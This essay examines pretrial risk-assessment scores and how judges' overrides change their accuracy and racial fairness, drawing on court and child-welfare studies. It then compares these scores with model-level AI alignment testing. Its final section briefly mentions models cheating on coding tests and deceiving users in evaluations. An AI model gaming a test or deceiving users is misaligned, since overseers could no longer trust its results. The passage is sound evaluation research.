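| No telephone number | Not particularly | Less likely to release |
| Out-of-state address | Not particularly | Less likely to release |
| Violent charge involving an adult victim | Yes | More likely to release |
| Aggravating factor noted by a pretrial officer, such as a threat to a victim | Yes | More likely to release |

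Lower-skill judges were also about 10 points more likely to set money bail, although the report had no information on what a defendant could afford. Higher-skill judges more often required supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. Twenty-eight judges answered a survey about what they considered when setting money bail. Those in the higher-skill group gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

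Lower-skill judges also overreacted to other defendants' cases. Angelova and colleagues found that after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, even though the judge had usually not released that person and the next defendants had nothing to do with the case.

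Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Lower-skill judges accounted for the fall, while higher-skill judges showed no significant change. The misconduct rate among released defendants did not detectably improve. In the notation of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the earlier case is part of ε, the noise in a judge's prediction, but the judge would see it as a reason for caution.

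The case information in the table explains only part of the difference in skill. The misconduct rate under lower-skill judges was 3.5 points higher than under the instrument. The judges' predictable responses to everything the researchers could code from the reports accounted for about one point of that gap. The rest could come from inconsistency or from details the researchers could not code, so the explanation for why some judges do better is much less certain than the finding that they do.

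Higher-skill judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more evenly than the instrument did, which suggests that accuracy and racial fairness did not conflict here. Angelova and colleagues argue that no single rule on overrides suits every judge. Most judges in the city would have done better by following the instrument's ranking, but requiring all judges to follow it would have lost the improvements that the best ones made.

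### The same case before different judges

If judges drew on the same extra information in the same way, similar defendants should get similar decisions from different judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* tested this with 22,361 bail decisions made in Harris County between 2020 and 2025. It examined whether magistrates granted a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, in cases that the county's rules left to individual judgement. It did not study a risk score.

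The researchers matched each case they picked with two similar ones, one that the same magistrate had decided and one that a different magistrate had decided. They counted cases as similar if the recorded facts were nearly the same, giving the most weight to factors such as age and offence. The same magistrate made the same decision in similar cases 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time.

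The researchers describe 55 percent agreement as close to random guessing, but the right benchmark is unclear. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all hearings, and two magistrates who each refused at that rate by chance would agree about 71 percent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Agreement below that level suggests that some magistrates were far more lenient than others, or that the comparison overrepresented cases in which a magistrate granted a bond. The gap between 55 and 76 percent is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

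The 76 percent is probably too high as well. Before the comparison, the researchers removed about 18 percent of cases because no simple model of the magistrate's own habits could predict the decision. Leaving out these less predictable decisions makes the magistrates look more consistent.

The researchers read the files for 100 of those cases and found an explanation for every one. Some contained form errors, and others were explained by charges in other counties or by details of the offence that the data did not record. The researchers call all of this noise, but to the magistrate only the form errors are noise. The other explanations are examples of U, the judge's extra information. The study had no data on how defendants behaved after release, so it cannot show whether magistrates used that information well.

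For most magistrates, a decision tree with at most five levels of questions could reproduce at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions. The trees differed between magistrates. Age mattered to all 21, but in different ways. The models of two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94 percent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. If those two magistrates received the same risk score for a young defendant, one might well override it and the other follow it, and both would be consistent with their own past decisions.

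### A child-protection agency where a score helped

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with a better result. Child-protection agencies receive far more reports of suspected abuse or neglect than they can investigate. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to visit, and they investigated around 30 percent of reports. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see an algorithm's score for about half of the families, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children.

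The algorithm predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years and turned the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. Its AUC was 0.76, higher than that of most pretrial instruments. Workers did not have to look at the score, and no score required an investigation, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Children in families assigned to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations. By comparison, children the agency placed in foster care were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. The total number of investigations did not change, but workers investigated more of the children at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health.

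They did not do this by investigating more families with high scores. The model summarised a family's history but did not use the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud. Grimon and Mills analysed notes from the meetings and found that teams with the score talked more about family structure and about how a family's circumstances had changed. They suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together the history, so they could focus more on the current report.

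The workers also seem to have considered whether a visit would help, which is a different question from which child faces the greatest risk. Simulations by Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone, but the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided by itself.

The social workers' conditions differed from those in bail courts in several ways. Their training included examples of when not to follow the score. They knew what information the model used, and they had important information that it lacked. Extra information can't be the whole explanation, because judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had it and most of them used it badly. Those judges usually decided alone, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, while the social workers discussed each family until they all agreed.

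The decision to investigate a family may also have affected outcomes more than the decision to set cash bail. An investigation can protect a child, whereas cash bail seems to have changed few people's behaviour in Dane County. The benefit was also easier to measure, because hospital records covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their families, which avoided the selective labels problem.

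The evidence for the benefit is good but not overwhelming. The fall in the combined index was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but had not specified how to combine them. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm, but Black children made up about 4 percent of the sample, too few to show that the same would happen in a more diverse county.

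The trial also can't show which difference from bail courts mattered most. Grimon and Mills found that the score narrowed disparities more in larger teams, which fits the idea that discussion helped. But workers were not assigned to teams at random, and nobody in the trial used the score alone.

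## Where fairness was lost between the score and the outcome

Researchers usually test a risk score by comparing its predictions with later arrests or missed court dates, but the judge's decision matters most to a defendant. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) used the example of pretrial risk assessment to argue that computer scientists who design fair algorithms often leave that decision out. They call this mistake the framing trap and define it as failing to model the entire system in which fairness is supposed to hold.

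### Three frames

Selbst and colleagues describe three boundaries that a researcher can draw around a score. One of these, the algorithmic frame, contains the facts that go into the score, the outcome it predicts and the formula that connects them. A researcher in this frame can measure accuracy, as Lovins and Magnuson did when they calculated AUC values for Multnomah County. Selbst and colleagues say that fairness can't be defined in this frame because the formula's only purpose is to match the recorded outcomes.

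The data frame adds the inputs and outcomes, including whom they describe and how officials recorded them. Researchers using this frame can compare racial groups or ask whether arrests are a good measure of crime. Nearly all of the Broward County dispute took place in this frame.

The sociotechnical frame adds the judge and the court. This larger system produces release, bail or detention, and Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness should be judged by these results. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) applies the same reasoning to bail. Even if a score predicts missed court dates equally well for every group, that doesn't show that decisions at the hearing are fair, because risk is only a stand-in for the decision.

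It is hard to dispute that nobody can promise fair decisions without knowing how the people who make them will behave. Selbst and colleagues also make the stronger claim that calling a tool fair apart from its social setting is a category error. This goes too far, because calibration by race is a useful property that researchers can test without observing any hearings.

A fairness guarantee that holds in one court may fail in another. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap, and note that concerns about fairness can differ even between courts doing the same job. The PSA is an obvious candidate for this problem because counties attach different recommendations to the same scores.

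### How equal scores lead to unequal decisions

Selbst and colleagues imagine a developer who promises that if a court uses certain cut-offs, the racial disparity in treatment will not exceed a set percentage. Judges' decisions can still push the disparity above that limit, as simple algebra shows.

Take the people in one group who would not reoffend if released. Let F be the share of them whom the score flags as high risk. Let h be the share of those flags that the judge follows, and o the share of lenient recommendations that the judge overrides. If "harsh" means cash bail or detention, the share of these people whom the judge treats harshly is

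false positive rate of the decisions = hF + o(1 − F)

The term hF covers people the score flagged, and o(1 − F) covers people the judge treated harshly even though the score had not flagged them. The table gives two examples, each with two groups.

| Example | Group | F | h | o | False positive rate of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores, unequal decisions | A | 20% | 100% | 10% | 28% |
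| | B | 20% | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Unequal scores, equal decisions | A | 30% | 60% | 4% | 20.8% |
| | B | 20% | 90% | 3.5% | 20.8% |

In the top example, the score has the same false positive rate for both groups and the judge follows every flag. The whole 16-point gap arises because the judge overrides lenient recommendations more often for group B. In the bottom example, the score has a higher false positive rate for group A, but the judge rejects more of that group's flags and the inequality disappears.

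If F is the same in both groups, the decisions have equal false positive rates only when

F(h_A − h_B) + (1 − F)(o_A − o_B) = 0

Parity therefore survives if judges follow flags equally often in both groups and also override lenient recommendations equally often. Otherwise the two differences have to cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence. For example, if the algorithm flags 20 percent of each group and judges override lenient recommendations one percentage point more often for group B, they would have to follow flags four points less often for that group.

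A court can't easily check this condition from its own files, because the rates h and o apply to people who would not reoffend, and the court doesn't know how the people it detained would have behaved. Equal override rates across all defendants don't guarantee equal rates among those who would not reoffend.

The rates can differ between groups for several reasons, only some of which involve judges treating people differently by race. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) cites evidence that judges in Broward County penalised Black defendants more than white ones for scoring just above the thresholds for medium and high risk. Green, who also ran the online experiments with Chen, supports prison abolition and is sceptical of risk scores in general. The finding is still important because defendants just above and just below a threshold have similar predicted risk.

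In Kentucky, part of the racial gap arose because Black and white defendants tended to appear before different judges. Suppose city judges override 30 percent of lenient recommendations and rural judges override 10 percent, and each judge treats the races alike. If 80 percent of Black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants appear in the city, the override rate o is 26 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants.

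A judge can also break parity by applying a stricter or more lenient cut-off than the developer did. Suppose a score flags everyone with 5 or more points, and in each group this includes 20 of every 100 people who would not reoffend. Of those 20, 12 have 8 or more points in group A, but only 5 do in group B. A judge who detains only people with 8 or more points, whatever their race, will have a false positive rate of 12 percent for group A and 5 percent for group B. Selbst and colleagues describe this problem when they write that a judge's changes can "shift" the threshold and weaken the guarantee.

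Judges who respond to the score in the same way for everyone will usually shrink its inequalities. If h and o are the same for both groups, the gap in decisions is

(h − o) × (F_A − F_B)

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges followed 46 percent of recommendations to detain and overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release, so h − o was about 0.34. If Broward's judges had responded to COMPAS flags in the same way, the 22-point gap in its false positive rates would have shrunk to about 7.5 points in their decisions. This is only a rough illustration, because the city's figures cover all defendants, not just those who would have stayed out of trouble. If judges detained flagged and unflagged defendants at the same rate (h = o), the score would have no effect on this error rate.

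Combining a fair judge with a fair score can produce unfair decisions. Suppose that in each of two groups, a judge working alone would detain 30 of every 100 people who would not reoffend. A score flags 30 of the same 100, including 15 whom the judge would have detained anyway. The judge then sees the score but uses it differently for each group. In group A, the judge detains the 45 people whom either the judge considers risky or the score flags. In group B, the judge detains only the 15 who meet both conditions.

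*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) calls this behaviour selective compliance and shows that an algorithm meeting the usual fairness criteria can make decisions less fair than the human's own. The paper proposes "compliance-robust" recommendations, which never make decisions less fair, whichever ones the human follows. For example, recommendations could depart from a judge's usual decisions only in the direction that narrows the existing gap, and never by enough to reverse it, so that the gap can't grow whichever ones the judge accepts.

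The paper tested the approach on Virginia sentencing data and found significant gains in fairness compared with a policy that ignored how judges comply with advice. But the best recommendations may fail an ordinary fairness test when considered alone. A court would have to accept that failure in the expectation that the final decisions would be fairer. It would also need a good estimate of what its judges would do without advice. If the recommendations differed openly by race, they would face the same legal objection as separate cut-offs.

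### Changes before the judge decides

Fairness can also be lost before the score reaches the judge, when staff adjust the information they enter. In one study that Green cites, staff played down risk factors for minority defendants accused of low-level offences, but interpreted information about sexual and violent offenders to produce high scores.

Risk assessment instruments also go out of date. Green summarises an argument by John Logan Koepke and David Robinson that bail reform can make old training data misleading. Developers fit a score to data on people released under earlier conditions. If a court then starts texting defendants reminders of their hearings, fewer of them miss court, but the score still reflects the period before the reminders and so overestimates their risk. Koepke and Robinson call these overestimates "zombie predictions".

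In the PSA's development data, 31 percent of people with a failure-to-appear score of 4 missed court. If reminders cut missed court dates by a quarter, that rate would fall to about 23 percent. If everyone's risk fell in the same proportion, the AUC would barely change, because people's ranking by risk would stay the same. A court that checked only the AUC would not notice that its scores now overstated risk.

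Reminders may also help some groups more than others. Suppose that 40 percent of people with a certain score used to miss court in each of two groups. With reminders, the figure falls to 30 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other, perhaps because more people in the first group lack transport. The score was calibrated by group when the developers tested it but no longer is, although nobody has changed the formula.

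An old score could also underestimate risk after a reform. If the reform releases people whom earlier judges would have detained, the training data contain few defendants like them. Some of those judges may have had good reasons for detention that were not in the record, so the score would not account for them. Koepke and Robinson's argument is therefore a good reason to revalidate a score after a reform, but not to assume that it always overestimates risk. Revalidation takes time because researchers have to wait to see how the newly released people behave.

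Officials can also change what a tool recommends without changing its predictions. In New Jersey, after police rearrested several people released on certain gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to recommend detention for everyone arrested on those charges, whatever their predicted risk. Green reports that the state soon extended this to more offences. In 2017, the federal immigration agency ICE changed its risk tool to recommend detention in every case.

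Under ICE's rule, the recommendations have a false positive rate of 100 percent for every group. The rates are equal, but the tool no longer distinguishes one person from another.

### The courts compared

The table sets out what researchers established about each score and what happened when judges had it.

| Place | Established for the score | What judges did | Outcomes | Disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
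| Broward County | Roughly calibrated by race, with unequal false positive rates | Confined fewer people with low scores and more with high scores | Confinement fell | Racial gap in confinement widened |
| New York City | Simulated gains in both safety and release | Never used the algorithm | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kentucky | Same default for everyone at a given risk level | Median judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time | Small rise in releases, which faded | Racial gap in non-financial release grew from 2 to 10 points |
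| Virginia | Weak prediction (AUC 0.579) | Diverted 44% of people recommended for it | No detectable fall in incarceration or crime | No clear statewide change by race; young people did worse relative to older people |
| Travis County | Tool developed in Ohio | Granted more non-financial bonds at first | Detention fell for two months | Gains seem to have gone mainly to poor defendants |
| Dane County | PSA sorted people only modestly | Departed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases | No effect on arrests, missed court dates or days in jail | No significant effect on racial fairness |
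| Mid-Atlantic city | Ranked defendants better than 90% of judges did | Overrode 54% of recommendations to detain | More misconduct than under the instrument's ranking | Better judges were more even-handed than the instrument |

Kentucky is the clearest example of a fairness guarantee failing in use, because judges overrode a uniform default more often for Black defendants. If judges in Broward did penalise Black defendants more for crossing a threshold, predictive parity would have failed there in a similar way. A flag would have meant about the same risk for both groups but led to a heavier penalty for Black defendants.

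Nobody has tested the New York gains in use, so we can't say they failed. Calibration in Broward did not fail, because it is a property of the scores, not of bail decisions.

In Virginia, Travis County and Dane County, the promised benefit did not arrive or did not last. Judges may not have been the main obstacle. Virginia's score was weak, and in Dane County bail seems to have changed few people's behaviour, so the tools might have achieved little even if judges had always followed the recommendations. Kentucky later replaced its own instrument with the PSA, and Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements*, note that the change did not alter detention rates.

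Early reports of success can also be wrong. According to Viljoen and colleagues, the Arnold foundation first reported that reoffending fell as soon as courts adopted the PSA. Stevenson reanalysed the data and concluded that delays in processing cases had created the apparent fall.

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges mainly lost accuracy rather than fairness. Of the courts in the table, only Kentucky's provide strong evidence that equal recommendations turned into unequal decisions.

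### What the systematic reviews found

Seven places are a small sample, and researchers may have chosen them because they were unusual. Two systematic reviews cover more. Viljoen and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2017 that compared people assessed with a risk tool to people who were not. The 22 studies they found covered 1,444,499 adults and juveniles at 30 sites, but only one study was randomised.

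In the 13 studies with enough data to combine, tools were associated with fewer "restrictive placements", meaning detention, incarceration or continued custody. The pooled odds ratio was 0.63, which would lower a custody rate of 40 percent to about 30 percent. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, also a small improvement.

The reviewers rated 13 of the 22 studies as having a serious risk of bias, and both results lost statistical significance when they removed studies with that rating. Many studies did not check whether people assessed with a tool had similar records to people who were not. Incarceration was falling nationally in some of these years, and several sites introduced alternatives to detention at the same time as the tool. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence that tools reduce custody as low.

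The averages also combine opposite effects. In one group of juvenile courts, the custody rate fell from 46–47 percent to 31–33 percent at sites that had used custody heavily, but rose from 8 percent to 21 percent at a site that had used it little. A tool may pull courts towards a common standard, which helps defendants in harsh courts and hurts those in lenient ones.

Only six studies in the review examined race. In five of them, custody fell for people of colour, but it sometimes fell more for white people, which widened the racial gap. The best result came from juvenile detention in Multnomah County, where admissions fell by 57 percent for Black youths and 41 percent for white youths. The designers had tried to avoid racial bias, for example by asking whether a responsible adult was present instead of whether the family was intact.

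That study and four others had a serious risk of bias. In the sixth, Stevenson's study of Kentucky, controlling for factors such as age, gender and charge halved the racial gap in non-financial release. Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence on racial disparities insufficient to support any conclusion.

Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, updated the search to July 2023, looked only at race and ethnicity, and found 21 articles. They distinguish test bias, when a score predicts differently for different groups, from disparate impact, when using the score leads to harsher treatment of one group than before.

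| Finding | Articles | Quality: strong / moderate / weak |
|---|---|---|
| No new or larger disparity | 10 | 5 / 7 / 6 for these and the next row combined |
| Smaller disparity | 8 | see above |
| Disparate impact | 3 | 1 / 0 / 2 |

One of the three articles on disparate impact unexpectedly found that white probationers with low scores got longer sentences than Black probationers with similar scores. The other two, which the reviewers rated as weak, found harsher treatment of Black defendants. One of those two was Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper on Virginia, whose published version found no evidence of a wider racial gap statewide.

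The review therefore does not support the idea that risk scores usually make racial disparities worse. Lawson and colleagues go further and conclude that there is enough evidence to support using the instruments. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own quality ratings. Of the five strong articles that found no disparate impact, one was a simulation, and two examined only the period after the tool's adoption, so they couldn't directly show whether disparities had grown. Only the other two compared disparities before and after adoption.

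Counting articles also gives large and small effects equal weight, and a study too small to detect a wider gap counts toward the total finding no disparate impact. The three articles listed as finding disparate impact do not include Albright's Kentucky study, which found a wider gap.

Evan Lowder and colleagues (2023) studied several jurisdictions that adopted a pretrial tool. The tool's predictions were racially biased, yet adopting it did not worsen disparities in release, and non-financial release rose for both Black and white defendants. This is the reverse of what happened in Kentucky. Stevenson and Doleac similarly concluded that trying to fix bias in the score alone "will not necessarily reduce bias in use" (quoted in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai).

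### Judges without a score

Defenders of risk assessment argue that courts should compare decisions made with a score to decisions made without one, instead of comparing them to perfect fairness. Lawson and colleagues make this comparison part of their definition of disparate impact. Let D stand for a group's false positive rate when judges have the score and J for the rate when they don't. The score's effect on the gap between groups A and B is then

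(D_A − D_B) − (J_A − J_B)

If judges wrongly detain 40 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B without a score, and 30 and 22 percent with one, the score reduces the gap from 15 points to 8 but doesn't eliminate it. Rejecting the score because it is imperfect would mean more wrongful detentions in both groups.

Judges working alone have serious weaknesses. Arnold and colleagues found that differences in risk didn't explain most of the racial gap in New York release rates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also cite an experiment in which a rule based on only two facts best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

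But the argument doesn't show that testing the score is enough, because such a test measures neither D nor J. In Kentucky, the comparison with earlier practice makes the result look bad.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses a new randomised trial of the PSA in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone. The researchers observed all the information the judges had when they decided, which should make it easier than before to tell judges' good use of extra information from noise.

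### When an override corrects an error

The formula for false positives can make overrides look worse than they are, because it leaves out people who would reoffend. For them, let M be the share whom the score fails to flag, h′ the share of flags that the judge follows and o′ the share of lenient recommendations that the judge overrides. The share of these people whom the judge treats leniently is

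false negative rate of the decisions = (1 − h′)(1 − M) + (1 − o′)M

A skilled judge follows flags and overrides lenient recommendations more often for people who would reoffend than for people who would not. Suppose a score has a false positive rate of 20 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent. Among people who would not reoffend, two judges each follow half the flags and override a tenth of the lenient recommendations, so each judge's false positive rate falls to 18 percent.

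Among people who would reoffend, the skilled judge follows 90 percent of flags and overrides 30 percent of lenient recommendations, which gives a false negative rate of 34 percent. Both of this judge's error rates are lower than the score's. The other judge can't distinguish people who would reoffend from those who wouldn't, so overrides equally often in both groups and has a false negative rate of 66 percent.

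In the mid-Atlantic city, about one judge in ten did better than the instrument, and the Colorado social workers seem to have improved on their algorithm, so departing from a score is not necessarily a mistake. Some overrides, such as leniency towards young people in Virginia, may have nothing to do with prediction.

Even accurate overrides can treat groups unequally. If judges have better information about white defendants, perhaps because more of them can afford a lawyer who presents it, the judges may correct more of the score's mistakes for white people. Accuracy would then improve for everyone, but the racial gap would grow.

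### The price of binding rules

A legislature could preserve a score's properties by requiring judges to follow it. If h is 100 percent and o is zero, the false positive rate of the decisions is F, so any parity in the score carries over, as does any inequality, such as the gap in Broward's false positive rates.

If judges in Virginia had strictly followed the risk scores, young people would have fared worse relative to older ones and, by the published article's estimate, recidivism would have risen slightly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that this estimate is based on the assumption that jailed people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges jailed the riskier people at each score for reasons not in the data, the true increase would be larger.

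Binding rules also give more power to other officials. Green compares risk scores to the federal Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which tied sentences to guidelines to limit judges' discretion. Much of that discretion passed to prosecutors, who choose the charges, and both incarceration and racial disparities rose. With a binding risk score, whoever writes the recommendations would have similar influence. New Jersey's change for gun charges would have required judges to detain everyone charged, including low-risk defendants.

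A rule that binds judges only when the recommendation is lenient avoids part of this problem. With o at zero, the false positive rate of the decisions is hF, which can't exceed the score's own rate, F, for any group. Judges could still follow flags more often for Black defendants, so the rule doesn't guarantee equal rates across groups.

The drawback is that judges could never detain someone the score wrongly rated as low risk. Judge Garcia, whom Esthappan observed, would have had to release the low-scoring defendant who had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Kentucky's Administrative Release programme limited this problem by applying only to low-scoring people charged with minor offences.

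## What the cases imply for claims that an AI model is aligned

Companies that develop AI models publish safety results that resemble the validation studies of risk scores. A model is usually called aligned if it does what its developer intends and doesn't pursue harmful aims of its own. To check this, testers run the model through many scenarios, such as a programming task that is easier to pass by cheating, and count how often it does something unwanted. A model-level alignment claim rests on these counts. For example, a developer might report that a model deceived its user in 0.1 percent of test conversations. That figure can be correct and useful, but it doesn't show what will happen once other people are using the model, just as an AUC of 0.7 doesn't show what will happen once judges are using a risk score.

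### The courtroom chain in an AI product

Suppose a health insurer offers its customers a chatbot built on another company's model. The AI industry calls the insurer an operator and the customers users. Each link in the courtroom chain has a rough counterpart in this arrangement.

| In court | In an AI product | In the insurer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's record | What the model receives | A customer's description of a headache |
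| Score | Model output | A list of possible causes |
| Recommendation | Product design and instructions | An instruction about when to suggest an ambulance |
| Judge | User or operator | The customer, who decides whether to go to hospital |
| Court | Deploying organisation | The insurer, which decides whether anyone reviews conversations |

A test of the model covers its output and, at best, a guess at the input it will receive. The insurer can change the rest. New Jersey's officials changed what courts recommended for gun charges without changing any predictions, and the insurer could do much the same by rewriting the chatbot's instructions. Two customers could also act differently on the same advice, as Kentucky's judges did with the same risk levels.

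A little notation shows what a test result leaves open. Let r be the share of outputs in real use that are bad in the way the tests look for. Let a be the chance that a bad output leads to harm, and m the chance that an acceptable output does, because someone misreads or misuses it. Then

harm per use = r × a + (1 − r) × m

This has the same form as the formula for a judge's false positives, with a and m in place of the rates at which judges follow flags and override lenient recommendations. The developer has measured only r_T, the rate of bad outputs in tests. To conclude that the product is safe, it needs an extra premise:

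*In use, the model misbehaves about as rarely as it did in the tests, and the people and systems around it rarely turn its acceptable outputs into harm.*

If r is not close to zero, those people and systems also have to stop most of the bad outputs. A developer who leaves out the premise falls into the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues described.

The premise matters more for some products than for others. The table compares two invented products built on the same model, one that gives advice and one that acts by itself.

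| Product | r | a | m | Harms per 100,000 uses | Harms if r were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 520 | 500 |
| Agent | 0.1% | 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 10 |

Perfect alignment would prevent 4 percent of the adviser's harms and 90 percent of the agent's. People who disagree about whether safety is a property of the model or of the whole system often have different products in mind.

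### Accidents and misuse

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares a well-known list of technical safety problems with real accidents. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to check on their operators but rarely used it, and federal investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a truck in Florida without braking. The driver could have taken over but relied too heavily on the system and was not ready to.

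Raji and Dobbe conclude that the crashes were caused mainly by how people engaged with the safety features, not by whether the features worked. The crashes do show that a person who can override a machine is a poor safeguard if they aren't paying attention. But the software also failed both times, and better software would have prevented both deaths. In the notation above, r and a were both too high, and reducing either would have helped.

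Their third case is closer to that of a court that ignores its risk score. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a highly effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. When the programme closed, no physician had been confident enough to use the tool on a patient.

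Misuse gives a stronger argument for looking beyond the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email is usually an ordinary email, which might mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Disinformation is similar, because a model that never wrote anything false could still help a propagandist. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

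In these cases m is large, and improving r will not reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They also want evaluators to measure marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with a model beyond what they could already do without it. Defenders of risk scores ask for the same kind of comparison.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their argument. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures that don't involve misuse. The argument has probably weakened for misuse too. In 2024 a model typically received one request at a time, but an agent that writes the email, builds the web page and collects the passwords has the whole attack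 in its context and could refuse to take part.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applies the general idea to testing by proposing three layers of evaluation: what the model can do, how people interact with it, and what effects it has on wider systems. Most existing safety tests belong to the first layer. Research on risk scores has covered all three, with validation studies in the first, Green and Chen's online experiments in the second and the Dane County trial in the third. Dobbe made the point again in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report.

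### A trial of medical advice

Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for people's over-reliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, where they thought studying the models made sense. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, suggests that studying the models alone would miss much of the problem. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios as though the events were happening to them. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

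Participants chose an action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought might be responsible. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions without seeing the first group's answers.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

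| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

In the transcripts, the models on average mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations. About 26 of the roughly 60 percentage points between the models' score and the participants' were therefore lost by the time the model gave its suggestions, and the other 34 were lost between those suggestions and the participant's final answer.

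One reason for the first loss is that people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The second loss occurred because participants could not tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

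Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They scored the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got that scenario right. They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient, which named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, the simulated patients' scores for naming conditions had no relationship with real people's scores, and their scores for choosing an action had only a weak one. Alignment tests often use one model to play the user of another, so they may also fail to predict how a model performs with real people.

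The trial probably overstates how much the users lost. When tested alone, the models received a complete description written by doctors, which no patient would provide. A response also counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. A newer model might ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, though Bean and colleagues doubt that higher test scores will necessarily help real users. Participants were also playing a role, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or might panic.

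The trial measured whether the models were useful, not whether they were aligned. It still tests the extra premise, because a developer who saw only the first row of the table would have wrongly predicted a large benefit. Experts lose some of a model's advantage too. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which AI assistance did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, and another in which a language model only marginally improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors did with or without its help. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the same problem, but the Colorado social workers apparently did not.

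### Reasons to test the model anyway

Model-level work still has value, and few people deny it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that aligning models is not useless. The dispute is mostly about how much a good result at the model level can prove.

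The practical reason to focus on the model is that its developer controls it but not its users. Kentucky's default depended on the decisions of hundreds of judges, but a developer who finds that a model gives dangerous advice can retrain it, and every product that uses the new version gets the improvement.

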